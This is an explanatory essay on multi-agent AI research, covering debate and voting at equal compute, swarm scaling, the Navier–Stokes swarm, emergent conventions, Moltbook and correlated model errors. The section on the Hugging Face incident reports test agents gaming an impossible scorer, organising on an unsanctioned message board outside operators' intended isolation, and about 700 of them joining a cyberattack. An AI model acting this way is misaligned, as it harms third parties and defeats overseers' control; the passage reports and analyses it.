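Communication costs computation, because other agents have to read every message. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works out how many independent attempts a debate could have paid for. If *K* agents debate for *T* rounds and each reads the others' latest answers, the debate uses as many tokens as this number of independent attempts:

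*KT* + (*T* − 1) × *K*(*K* − 1) × *r*

Here *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in one attempt, and the question makes up the rest. With five agents, two rounds and *r* at 0.5, the total is 10 + 10 = 20, so a fair test would compare this debate with a vote among 20 separate answers.

### Better results from the same computation

Many studies have compared teams of agents with a single quick answer from one model. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which the team beat the single answer. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared once the single model had several attempts. In one of the nine studies, a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for a single answer. A vote on the answers those five agents gave before debating was right 74.7% of the time.

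Debate can lower accuracy because agents that were right may switch to a wrong answer. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent has a 30% chance of becoming right, and a right agent has a 10% chance of becoming wrong. If 60% of the agents start out right, 66% are right after one round, but if 90% start out right, the share falls to 84%. In this example, debate raises accuracy if fewer than 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75%, of the agents start out right, and lowers it if more do.

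There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that teams outperform a single agent. Tran and Kiela (2026) point out in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* that agents write their messages from the material they have read, so the messages can't contain more information about the answer than the material does. A single agent that made perfect use of all the material would therefore do at least as well as any team that passed summaries around.

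Tran and Kiela, at Stanford, compared a single agent with five kinds of team on questions that require linking several facts. They gave each the same number of thinking tokens, the text a model writes while reasoning before it answers. With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% correct and the best team, which used debate, averaged 38.0%. With more tokens, the single agent was also either the best system or statistically level with the best. Debate clearly won with only 100 tokens, by 37.0% to 29.0%, but Tran and Kiela discount this result because the models hardly reasoned at all with so few tokens.

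The theory leaves two ways a team could outperform a single agent. First, real models overlook things in long or cluttered texts, so a team that divides the reading may recover information that a single agent would miss. Second, the argument covers only information available at the start. An agent that searches the web or runs an experiment learns something new, and several agents can do this at once.

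Kim, Gu and colleagues from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied tasks of this kind in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). They ran nine models as single agents and in four kinds of team on six benchmarks. They tested 260 configurations, 180 of them on the first four benchmarks. Each team as a whole had the same maximum number of steps as a single agent. The table compares each benchmark's best and worst type of team with a single agent.

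| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game *Minecraft* | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Across all the benchmarks and types of team, the average change was −0.3%. Financial analysis divides well because one agent can read the news about a merger, another can read the company's filings and a third can examine its operations, and a coordinator can then combine their findings. In the planning task, an agent must look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the object, in that order. Teams split this into separate jobs for looking up the recipe, checking the supplies and crafting, although only the crafting needed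 its own agent. They also used up limited steps sending messages.

Kim and colleagues also fitted a rule to their data, which is that extra agents tend to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This rule is a rough guide at best, because the statistical model behind it explained only 37% of the variation in held-out results, and debating teams gained 6% on office tasks even though single agents already succeeded 63% of the time. The poor results for independent agents are also little evidence about voting, because the program only joined their answers together.

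Teams of agents have also done no better than single agents on other tasks that require many steps. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a planner, an executor and a critic worked together on 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation. They succeeded 73.9% of the time, as often as a single agent, even when they had two to three times as much computation.

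But some recent teams outperformed a single agent at equal cost. *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) tested how well agents could speed up software for an AMD chip. After spending $300 each, a single Claude Opus 5.5 agent had made the software 1.65 times as fast, and a team using the same model had made it 2.13 times as fast. On a second task, the two were close after $200. The single agent was ahead on the workload it had been tuning for, while the team was ahead on two workloads it had not seen. With so few runs, chance could explain part of the difference.

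### Small teams and large ones

*Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026) used a guessing game to study whether bigger teams help more than smaller ones. The researchers, from NTT Research and Harvard, hid a country's flag and showed each agent a different small piece of it. Some pieces identified the country, while others fitted several flags. The agents then exchanged guesses in pairs.

With agents based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, average accuracy was highest in groups of 16 and fell in larger ones. The larger groups seldom agreed on a wrong country. They more often ended up split between the right country and a plausible rival, such as France and Peru.

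Sixteen is unlikely to be the best group size in general. In a version of the game where every agent saw all the guesses, better instructions on how to weigh them raised accuracy from 54% to 81%. Groups that mixed two models also did better than groups of either model alone. Pavlova and Tanaka warn against using the game to draw conclusions about the swarms that companies use.

Adding a few more agents to a group may make no difference. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) reports experiments in which agents discussed logic problems like the four-card puzzle. Discussion raised the average score from 0.72 to 0.79 in groups of three and from 0.72 to 0.80 in groups of five. The difference between the two group sizes is small enough that it could be due to chance.

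The most useful evidence on team size comes from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. They used 12 long tasks on which a computer could score every attempt, including formal proofs, structural design and code for graphics chips. They compared 100 agents working separately, in ten teams of ten, and in one team of 100. Each agent ran on the same fairly small model for 12 hours. Each team had a shared forum and no manager.

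Ten teams of ten agents beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. Wang and colleagues also tried a single team of 100 on four of the tasks. On all four, the ten teams beat it by 8% to 30%, and it scored lower than a team of 64.

A simple model explains most of this. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of *N* attempts scores on average μ + σ*a*, where *a* grows slowly with *N*. It is about 1.54 for ten attempts and 2.51 for a hundred. On a task of classifying the points in a network, the figures were as follows:

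- A single agent averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 = 81.7.
- A team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 = 92.1.

The model predicts a 13% advantage for the small teams, and the measured advantage was 17%. One large team gets only one attempt, so if its result is ordinary, it has no other attempts that might have turned out better by luck.

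Sharing discoveries also helped, beyond the benefit of having more agents. On the same task, the best of ten separate agents averaged 69.1, ten points below a team of ten that worked for the same number of hours. Doubling a single agent's session from 6 to 12 hours raised its average only from 52.0 to 52.7, whereas two agents working together for 6 hours gained 5.4 points. Adding a manager to assign the work made the teams worse, although having a coordinator worked best for financial analysis in the study by Kim and colleagues. A manager is probably more useful when the parts of a task are obvious in advance than when the agents are searching for an idea.

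### Results that no single agent reached

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence that a team of agents can do what its members can't do alone. The researchers, from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, put identical agents in a shared workspace with a common log. Each agent had to choose a different approach and post its results with evidence. An agent could adopt another's approach only after seeing that it worked clearly better.

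The first test used the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, with agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Teams of five agents solved a game in 8.0% of trials, compared with 2.2% for the best of five agents working separately. It took 33 separate agents to match a team of five. In the game LP85, single agents failed in all 64 trials, while teams of five succeeded in 13 of 20.

Luck is unlikely to explain the team's result on LP85. A single agent failed all 64 trials, but its true success rate could still be as high as about 4.6% (at 95% confidence). Even at that rate, at least one of five separate agents would solve the game only 21% of the time, compared with 65% for the team. A single agent allowed as many moves as the whole team still peaked at 10%.

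Agents can build on one another's work, as three did when packing irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. One proposed placing each piece where it would touch the most others, but its program was slow and barely improved the score. Another rebuilt the method from the description in the log, made it faster and tried every rotation of each piece. The third then counted contact with the rectangle's sides as well. The team scored 0.945 in three hours. The best of 60 agents working alone scored 0.883, and the 20 team trials also used 60 agents in total.

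Park and colleagues also had agents write the smallest program they could for reading handwritten digits. Over 96 hours, a team of four agents got it down to 1,957 bytes. The best of four agents working separately reached 3,160 bytes, and the best known human solution was 2,461 bytes.

These gains appeared only under some conditions. Teams started slowly and fell behind separate agents when each member could write fewer than about 400,000 tokens. On two games, five agents sharing one agent's allowance of moves did worse than a single agent with the whole allowance. Teams also made less progress than separate agents on 7 of the 25 games. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, where agents couldn't reliably tell which partial solution was better, two cooperating agents did no better than two separate ones. Whether agents can judge partial solutions may be the main reason these results differ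 from those on debate. If nobody can check who is right, agents may give up a good answer for a bad one, whereas a reliable score lets the team keep its best work.

The claim that no single agent could solve LP85 also applies to only one model. Park and colleagues note that GPT-6 Astra now does well on ARC-AGI-3 by itself. Teamwork may therefore let weaker models do things before a stronger model can do them alone, which is valuable but less significant than a new kind of ability.

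### The same result sooner

For the largest teams with published results, the main benefit of adding more agents seems to be finishing sooner. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the technical document for Claude Opus 5.5 compares groups of 1, 10, 30 and 100 agents. The biggest improvement came between 1 agent and 10. After two hours, the group of 100 was far ahead of the groups of 10 and 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time.

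However, a team isn't always faster. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), teams wrote better code than single agents but used tools 44 to 140 times per task rather than about 20. Even when the lead agent could keep working while the others worked, teams took 1.4 to 3.1 times as long as single agents, depending on their instructions.

Toby Ord estimated how much faster a swarm works as it grows, using the λ from the growth equation for research. If one agent works at speed 1, *n* agents work at speed *n*^λ. Understanding AI reports that Ord puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol, close to economists' estimates for human teams.

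| Agents | Speed if λ = 0.5 | Speed if λ = 0.6 | Speed if λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 63 | 126 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 251 | 631 |

With λ at 0.6, ten agents finish in a quarter of the time but use 2.5 times as many agent-hours as one agent would. A thousand agents finish 63 times as fast and use 16 times as many agent-hours. The extra agent-hours can be worthwhile for someone who needs the answer this week, but they can be a poor use of a fixed budget.

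If λ were also 0.6 for AI research as a whole, it would be well below the value of about 1 that Chan and colleagues used for β (rising difficulty), and self-improvement in software would slow down. But Ord's figure describes how quickly a swarm finishes a given task. In a research field, agents can work on thousands of separate questions, so the work may be easier or harder to divide.

### The Navier–Stokes run

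OpenAI ran the best-known large swarm in September 2026, when roughly 10,000 agents worked on a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million to anyone who could settle whether solutions to the equations always stay smooth in three dimensions. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI claimed a proof that solutions can develop a singularity in finite time. A singularity here is a point where a solution breaks down, often because some quantity becomes infinite. The agents used an unreleased model that OpenAI called significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and the work cost "millions of dollars".

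According to OpenAI figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the agents reached their result about 88 hours after the first ones started. By then they had sent 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens. If all 10,000 had run the whole time, each would have written an average of about 13 million tokens and sent a message about every 20 minutes.

People gave the swarm some of its structure. OpenAI told separate groups of agents to work on versions of the problem that called for a proof or a disproof. It also gave the system easier problems, including one about the related Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's internal friction. Nearly 100 agents settled a version of the Euler problem in about 50 hours.

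GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and verifying it. This makes a hidden mistake in the reasoning unlikely, but people still have to confirm that the statement in Lean means the same as the prize problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* presented the problem as solved, while Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* was more cautious. TechSpot reported that mathematicians outside the company would now review the paper.

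Credit for the proof is also disputed. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had found a singularity in the Euler equations with an outside force acting on the fluid. According to Science News, vague rumours about their work prompted OpenAI to start its run. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that the company denied all allegations about the proof's origins. A rumour can show that a problem is worth attacking, but nobody has measured how much this one helped the agents.

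Noam Brown, who works on cooperation between agents at OpenAI, gave most of the credit to the power of the underlying model rather than the swarm. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said in a podcast interview that Understanding AI quotes. He also said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI didn't know because it had not run such an expensive comparison.

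Brown had no obvious reason to play down his own speciality, and the Euler result, with only about 100 agents, fits his view. But a share of the credit is hard to interpret without the missing comparison. If λ were 0.6 over this whole range, 1,000 agents would have needed about 15 days instead of 88 hours, and a single agent about two and a half years. The model could then deserve nearly all the credit for making the proof possible, even though finishing it in September depended almost entirely on the swarm.

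### A billion agents

Some forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend on running millions of AI researchers at once. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In an October 2026 essay for Noahpinion, Naam argued that running so many agents would achieve much less than one might expect. He accepted that more agents can solve many problems faster, but found that they did little to help AI solve harder problems. He therefore expected even a billion copies of today's models to struggle to make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest questions.

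Naam's argument depends on how quickly output grows as agents are added. If output grows as the number of agents raised to the power 0.5, doubling it takes four times as many agents. At a power of 0.1, it takes 1,024 times as many. Returns can also be logarithmic, which is weaker still. If every tenfold increase in agents adds five points to a score, going from 100 agents to a billion adds only 35 points. Naam thought the best data on larger teams showed logarithmic returns or worse.

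For copies that work separately, the bell-curve model supports him. The best of 100 agents should score about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a billion about 6.1. Ten million times as many agents would raise the advantage less than two and a half times. (The gain would be larger if a few attempts succeeded by much more than a bell curve allows, as may happen with real discoveries.)

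The argument is weaker for agents that cooperate, because developers have only recently begun training them to do so. Brown said that earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone and that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. OpenAI now sometimes trains models alongside other agents, gives them tools to send messages and rewards them for reaching goals together. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicts that this training will become more common as tasks get longer and the benefits of dividing them grow.

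Anthropic's scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, are consistent with this reply. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 83.7% as a single agent and 86.6% as a team. R&D World (2026) lists rises from 84.3% to 88.5% for Opus 4.8 and from 88.0% to 93.3% for Mythos 5. The teams thus made about 18%, 27% and 44% fewer errors than the single agents. These comparisons don't hold computation equal, so the later teams may simply have used more of it. Even so, the results fit poorly with the view that teams stop helping as single agents improve.

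Training won't remove every limit, because some steps have to happen in order. A thousand agents waiting for the same experiment learn its result no sooner than one agent would. Opus 5.5, a model from September 2026, gained little from using more than ten agents, which also suggests that recent progress has not solved the problem. But λ could rise. If it rose from 0.6 to 0.8, a thousand agents would work about 250 times as fast as one, instead of 63 times. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that forecasts need to estimate how quickly technology improves people's ability to use large amounts of research effort at once, which the usual growth models leave out.

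Naam's extrapolation is therefore more convincing about today's agents than about future ones. It extends results from at most about 100 agents to about a billion, and the experiments by Wang and colleagues show that even with 100 agents, the outcome depends on how they are organised. Naam acknowledged that he had less data than he would like and that the returns might change. Noah Smith, who introduced the essay, wasn't sure how much the question mattered while individual models kept improving so quickly.

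Brown didn't expect swarms of agents to speed up AI research a hundredfold any time soon, but he didn't rule out a threefold speedup.

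## How do populations of AI agents behave?

Large groups of AI agents can settle on shared habits without a leader, divide up work, and join projects that nobody assigned to them. They can also post alongside one another for weeks without visibly influencing each other. The outcome seems to depend largely on whether the agents remember earlier encounters and whether they gain anything by agreeing.

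### How a convention arises

A convention is an arbitrary choice that people keep making because everyone else does, such as shaking hands as a greeting. To find out whether agents form conventions without central direction, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 play the naming game, which researchers had already tried with people. It works as follows:

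1. A program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent chooses one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. The program shuffles the list of letters every time.
3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. The program adds the result to each agent's record, which holds its last five encounters, and picks another pair.

The instructions mention only one other player, so the agents don't know that they belong to a group, and nobody rewards the group for agreeing. If two agents start by each choosing one of ten letters at random, they match about one time in ten. In a version with two letters, an agent almost always kept its letter after a match and took its partner's after a mismatch. With ten letters, several are common at first. Once one becomes slightly more common than the rest, agents meet it and adopt it more often, until the whole group uses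 it. With three of the four models, groups agreed by the fifteenth round, and groups of 200 needed about as many rounds as groups of 24.

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) suspected that the models' training data had covered such games. They described the game to 14 language models. Most identified it as a coordination game and correctly answered that the best move after a match is to repeat it. Many also predicted that the players would converge.

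The original team answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025). Every model they queried described the game as having a single opponent. If agents always repeated whatever had worked once, pairs that first matched on different letters would keep using those letters, and the group would never agree. The reply is convincing about the group, but the models' training data may still explain some of what each agent does. That possibility matters more to researchers who want to use agents as stand-ins for people than to companies that use agents, because the companies' agents were trained on the same literature.

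### A bias that single agents lack

All ten letters were equally useful, yet groups settled on some much more often than others. Individual preference partly explains this. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, for example, groups settled on A because single agents favoured it from the start. But groups also developed a bias in cases where single agents had none.

Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the bias in a game with only two letters, Q and M. On their first turn, agents running Meta's Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically no different from chance. They were still neutral on their second turn, but chose M 56.3% of the time on their third. The model responded differently to mirror-image records. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next with a probability of 84.8%, while an agent that had played Q against M and then M against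 Q chose Q with a probability of only 45.1%. The two probabilities would be equal if the model had no preference. Even a slight preference for M makes every other agent more likely to meet M and adopt it.

The effect grows with the size of the group. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) measured how likely each model was to make each choice after every possible record, then used these probabilities to simulate much larger groups than could be run directly. When GPT-4o groups had to choose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100% as the groups grew. Luck decides the outcome in many small groups, because a word that gets ahead early soon fills most of the agents' records. In larger groups, the luck averages out and the model's slight preference decides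 the result.

Testing a single agent may not reveal the direction of a group's bias. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more settled on "gay". When choosing between "her" and "his", single agents from all four models had nearly the same tendencies, but groups running two of the models chose "her" and groups running the other two chose "his".

### Overturning a convention

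Flint Ashery and colleagues also introduced agents that always chose the other letter into groups that had already settled on one. The whole group switched if the number of these committed agents exceeded a critical level, and below that level both letters stayed in use. In similar experiments with people, the critical share was about 25%. For the AI agents, it ranged from 2% with Llama 3 (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% with Llama 2 (a majority of 16 agents in a group of 24).

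The critical share also depended on the letter, because groups gave up their favoured letter less readily. Llama 3.1 groups even abandoned the less favoured letter with no committed agents present. A population of agents can therefore be much easier or much harder to sway than a group of people, depending on the model and the convention.

These experiments used models from 2023 to early 2025, including some fairly small ones, and each group used only one model. They show that conventions and collective biases can arise among agents, but not how strong these effects are in models of late 2026 or in groups that mix models.

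### Moltbook

Researchers decided who met whom and what counted as success in the naming game, but no one did so on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Owners connect their agents, many of them run with the open-source tool OpenClaw, and the agents post, comment and vote while people mostly watch. The agents soon produced a lobster-themed religion. Mint's *AI with hands* reports that Elon Musk called the site the "very early stages of the singularity". Evans and colleagues saw it as an "embryonic" glimpse of a future with billions of interacting minds.

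The data show much less interaction than these remarks suggest. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers Moltbook's first three and a half days, when 6,159 agents wrote 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments. Posts that drew comments typically got the first one within 24 seconds, but 93.5% of comments received no reply and no thread went more than five levels deep. On Reddit, a similar site for people, threads commonly reach ten levels or more once a conversation develops.

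Replies between agents also mostly went one way. If agent A had replied to agent B, B had replied to A only about 20% of the time, compared with 30% to 70% on some human networks. *Form Without Function* (2026), which examined far more exchanges, puts the figure at 3.3%. The lower figure may partly reflect the site's growth, because two agents are less likely to meet again on a bigger site. In the same study, 64.6% of comments had no argumentative connection to the post they answered, and agents increasingly rephrased earlier text as threads got longer.

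Holtz found that 34.1% of the agents' messages duplicated another word for word, and that seven templates, including advertisements for a cryptocurrency, made up 16.1% of all messages. The remaining messages had little wording in common. Cumulative culture also requires improving what is copied, but these agents mostly copied a text unchanged or not at all.

The agents also did not seem to learn from one another. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) looked at whether agents' writing changed as they spent time on Moltbook. The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void* summarises the results, which cover nearly 39,000 active authors. Agents moved towards the kinds of post that had earned them votes no more than chance would produce. Commenting on another agent's post did not make an agent's later writing more like that post, and the most active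 agents changed the least.

These results look like the opposite of those from the naming game, where agents conformed within a few rounds. The software could explain much of the difference. According to *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), agents on Moltbook lack a lasting memory of their social encounters and respond mainly to the text in front of them. In the naming game, each agent received a record of its recent encounters and earned points for matching. Without such a record or reward, agents have little ability or reason to conform.

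The site looks more human in its overall statistics. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments. A few agents and posts got most of the attention, and interest in a post faded much as it does on human sites. But discussions did not grow in proportion to votes, whereas they do among people. Holtz points out that networks with no real social life can also have human-looking overall statistics, so replies and influence are better evidence of social life.

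### How much people steered

The owner of a Moltbook agent writes files that set its personality, beliefs and posting rules. *When Agents Talk* (2026) calls the result a "programmable persona" but notes that some owners probably leave their agents much more freedom than others. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reports that agents follow these files far more closely than the reactions of other agents. But an agent allowed to edit its own file can drift from the character its owner described.

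People could also write the posts themselves, because anyone with an access key could post in an agent's name (*The Moltbook Illusion*, 2026). According to the same paper, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute checked several of the screenshots behind the headlines about conscious AI. He traced some to people's marketing accounts and found that others showed posts that had never existed on the site.

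Some Moltbook accounts were clearly automated. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found one that posted 6,384 times in 15 days, or about once every three and a half minutes around the clock. But automation doesn't show that the agent chose what to do, since an owner can also tell an agent to send spam. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) therefore treats the site as a hybrid of people and AI, which is the safest reading. This makes Moltbook weak evidence about what agents do when left alone, including whether they can form societies.

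### Why different models give similar answers

A population that mixes models from several companies may be less varied than it looks. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, repeating each request 50 times per model. To compare the answers, they used a program that turns each one into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. On a scale where 1 means identical, answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

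*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that Jiang and colleagues compared these scores with those for answers to unrelated requests, which naturally have little in common. Answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they look similar even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas scored above 0.8, a threshold the original paper had used. Pairs in the original data passed it two to three times as often, so there may still be a real effect, but a smaller one than the raw scores suggest.

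The river was also common in the new analysis, appearing in 80.5% of the metaphors for time from 15 more recent models, although time was among the least varied of the twelve topics tested. Changing the instructions made the answers more diverse, so developers don't necessarily have to retrain a model to get more variety.

Neither study collected people's answers for comparison. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, cite separate work that did, which found that models' answers to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do. Their own study compared the mistakes of 71 models on 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did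 more accurate models, even if they came from different companies.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. If the answer key is mistaken, good models will also agree on an answer marked as wrong. But shared training is a likely cause too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) lists three possible reasons: developers train their models on much of the same internet text, use similar designs, and refine the models with people's ratings, which may give them similar habits. A widespread error in the text could reach all of them. Jiang and colleagues add that some models may have learned from text that AI wrote.

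*The Oracle's Fingerprint* also reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Correlations this high can arise just because the models face the same outcomes, since an error here is the forecast minus the outcome. If two forecasters guessed randomly and independently, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, about events that happen half the time, their errors would have a correlation of 0.86.

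Agreement between models is weaker evidence that an answer is right when their errors are correlated. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is wrong about 2% of the time. Now suppose they are both wrong on 12% of the questions and choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. An answer they agree on is then wrong about 9% of the time. Adding more models of the same kind does little to help, just as adding jurors does little if they have all heard the same misleading evidence.

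### The agents in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Their behaviour is the best evidence so far that current models can organise themselves. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

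Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible because of unintended flaws in the test, and they looked for a general way to get a passing score anyway. A method that worked for one would help the others, so they had little reason to compete. One agent wrote "We've found other agents!" in its reasoning when it discovered the board.

Questions and requests were very common on the first evening. Within about two days, most activity was on a few large joint projects, and one agent had become the main coordinator. It noted in its reasoning that there were "too many duplicate efforts" and sent hundreds of assignments. METR estimates that these were about a tenth of all assignments on the board during the coordinator's active periods. Agents often passed on parts of their assignments. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with the coordinator.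 Agents with identical tasks formed "exact task teams", and the population developed shared signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP.

Some agents ran experiments for the "collective" even though doing so might make them fail their own tasks, and the group achieved things that no member could have achieved alone. The experiments were less of a sacrifice for some of these agents, who believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway.

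By the afternoon of 11 July, the vast majority of agents then using the board were taking part in the attack. Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. At least one agent thought it was malicious and refused. It is hard to tell how much of this was conformity, because the agents also shared a goal and, in many cases, probably the same habits of reasoning.

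METR's account has limits. Three researchers worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which METR said were often unreliable. A small fraction of the relevant messages was missing. Most of the tens of thousands of agents launched in the test never used the board, and a single incident can't show how often agents would organise themselves like this.

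### How far the comparison with people goes

Human groups also form conventions, assign roles and follow majorities. Agents may develop these habits by interacting, as people do, or reproduce them from human writing, which is full of committees, project owners and vetoes. The collective bias in the naming game suggests that it arose through interaction, because it differed from model to model and sometimes contradicted individual agents' preferences. The signals in the Hugging Face incident could easily have come from human writing, since people use the same words to manage projects.

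Agents can copy themselves, which has no close human equivalent. Evans and colleagues point out that an agent can split into two, give each version a different subtask and later combine the results. In the Hugging Face incident, the agent that later became the coordinator had the same task as the agent that started the board, and chose a name that would distinguish the two.

A common origin also changes how a group behaves. In a group of people, one member's slight preference for a letter may cancel out another's. Agents running the same model all have the same preference, so one too small to notice in a single agent can decide the outcome for thousands.

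Finally, most of these agents had no lasting stake in the group. The points in the naming game had no value outside it, and agents on Moltbook kept no lasting memory of one another. Many of the runs in the Hugging Face incident ended on 12 July, and activity on the board dropped sharply by the end of the next day. Reputation keeps many human groups honest, since someone who breaks a promise to colleagues may have to face them for years. But it can have little effect among agents unless developers give them lasting identities and memories.

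## Will the next leap be one mind or a society of minds?

The best-known recent argument for a society of minds comes from a 2026 essay in *Science* by the sociologist James Evans, the philosopher Benjamin Bratton and the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas. They call the old picture of a "single, titanic mind" almost certainly wrong. They still expect a leap, but one made by billions of people and AI agents working together. They may well be right that many minds will take part, but we still wouldn't know who controls those minds or how quickly they would change the world.

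### The argument for a plural explosion

The essay's reasoning has five steps:

1. Earlier leaps in intelligence came from new social units rather than from better individual brains.
2. Reasoning is a social process, even when one person does it alone.
3. AI is following the same path. Language models learned from the record of human communication, reasoning models argue with themselves, and agents now work in groups.
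4. The next leap will therefore be plural too, with intelligence "growing like a city".
5. Policy should build institutions for mixed societies of people and agents, instead of trying to prevent a single all-powerful machine that may never exist.

Evans and colleagues give three examples to support the first step: primate intelligence grew with group size, language helped knowledge accumulate, and people invented writing, law and bureaucracy. The last example is the most persuasive. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the whole system did for the economy, yet the system did something no scribe could have done alone. The primate example is weaker, because later studies found little or no effect of group size on the brain. Language and culture also needed brains that could learn them. Small children are better than chimpanzees at learning from others, which is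 an ability of each child, so better brains and better groups probably developed together.

The second step draws on Mercier and Sperber's theory that reasoning evolved for argument, which fits the experiments on group discussion but remains unproven.

Even if both steps were secure, the fourth would not follow automatically. People have had to work together to get more thinking done because nobody can enlarge a brain, copy it or connect it directly to another. Developers can build a larger model and copy it. The history of human intelligence shows what groups achieved with brains of nearly fixed size, a limit machines do not have.

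### A conversation inside one model

The third step relies heavily on a study that Evans and Agüera y Arcas helped to write. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) examined the text that reasoning models write before they answer. They argue that the text resembles a conversation between people with different characters and expertise, and that writing this way helps the models reason.

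They gave 8,262 problems, including logic, mathematics and science questions, to two reasoning models and four ordinary ones. The most useful comparisons are between models with a common origin: DeepSeek-R1 with the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B with the ordinary Qwen-2.5-32B. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read every text and counted four conversational behaviours:

- asking a question and then answering it
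- switching to a different point of view
- contradicting an earlier point of view
- reconciling two points of view

A person also rated a sample. Their counts agreed with Gemini's at between 0.63 and 0.86, depending on the behaviour, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

The share of texts containing questions with answers was 35 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3, and 46 points higher for QwQ-32B than for its counterpart. For changes of view, the differences were 21 and 38 points. Kim and colleagues controlled for text length, so the reasoning models did not seem more conversational merely because they wrote more. DeepSeek-R1 also showed more conversational behaviour on harder problems. On one chemistry question, it interrupted itself to object that it had the wrong molecule in mind, while DeepSeek-V3 never corrected itself and settled on a wrong answer as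 "a reasonable estimate".

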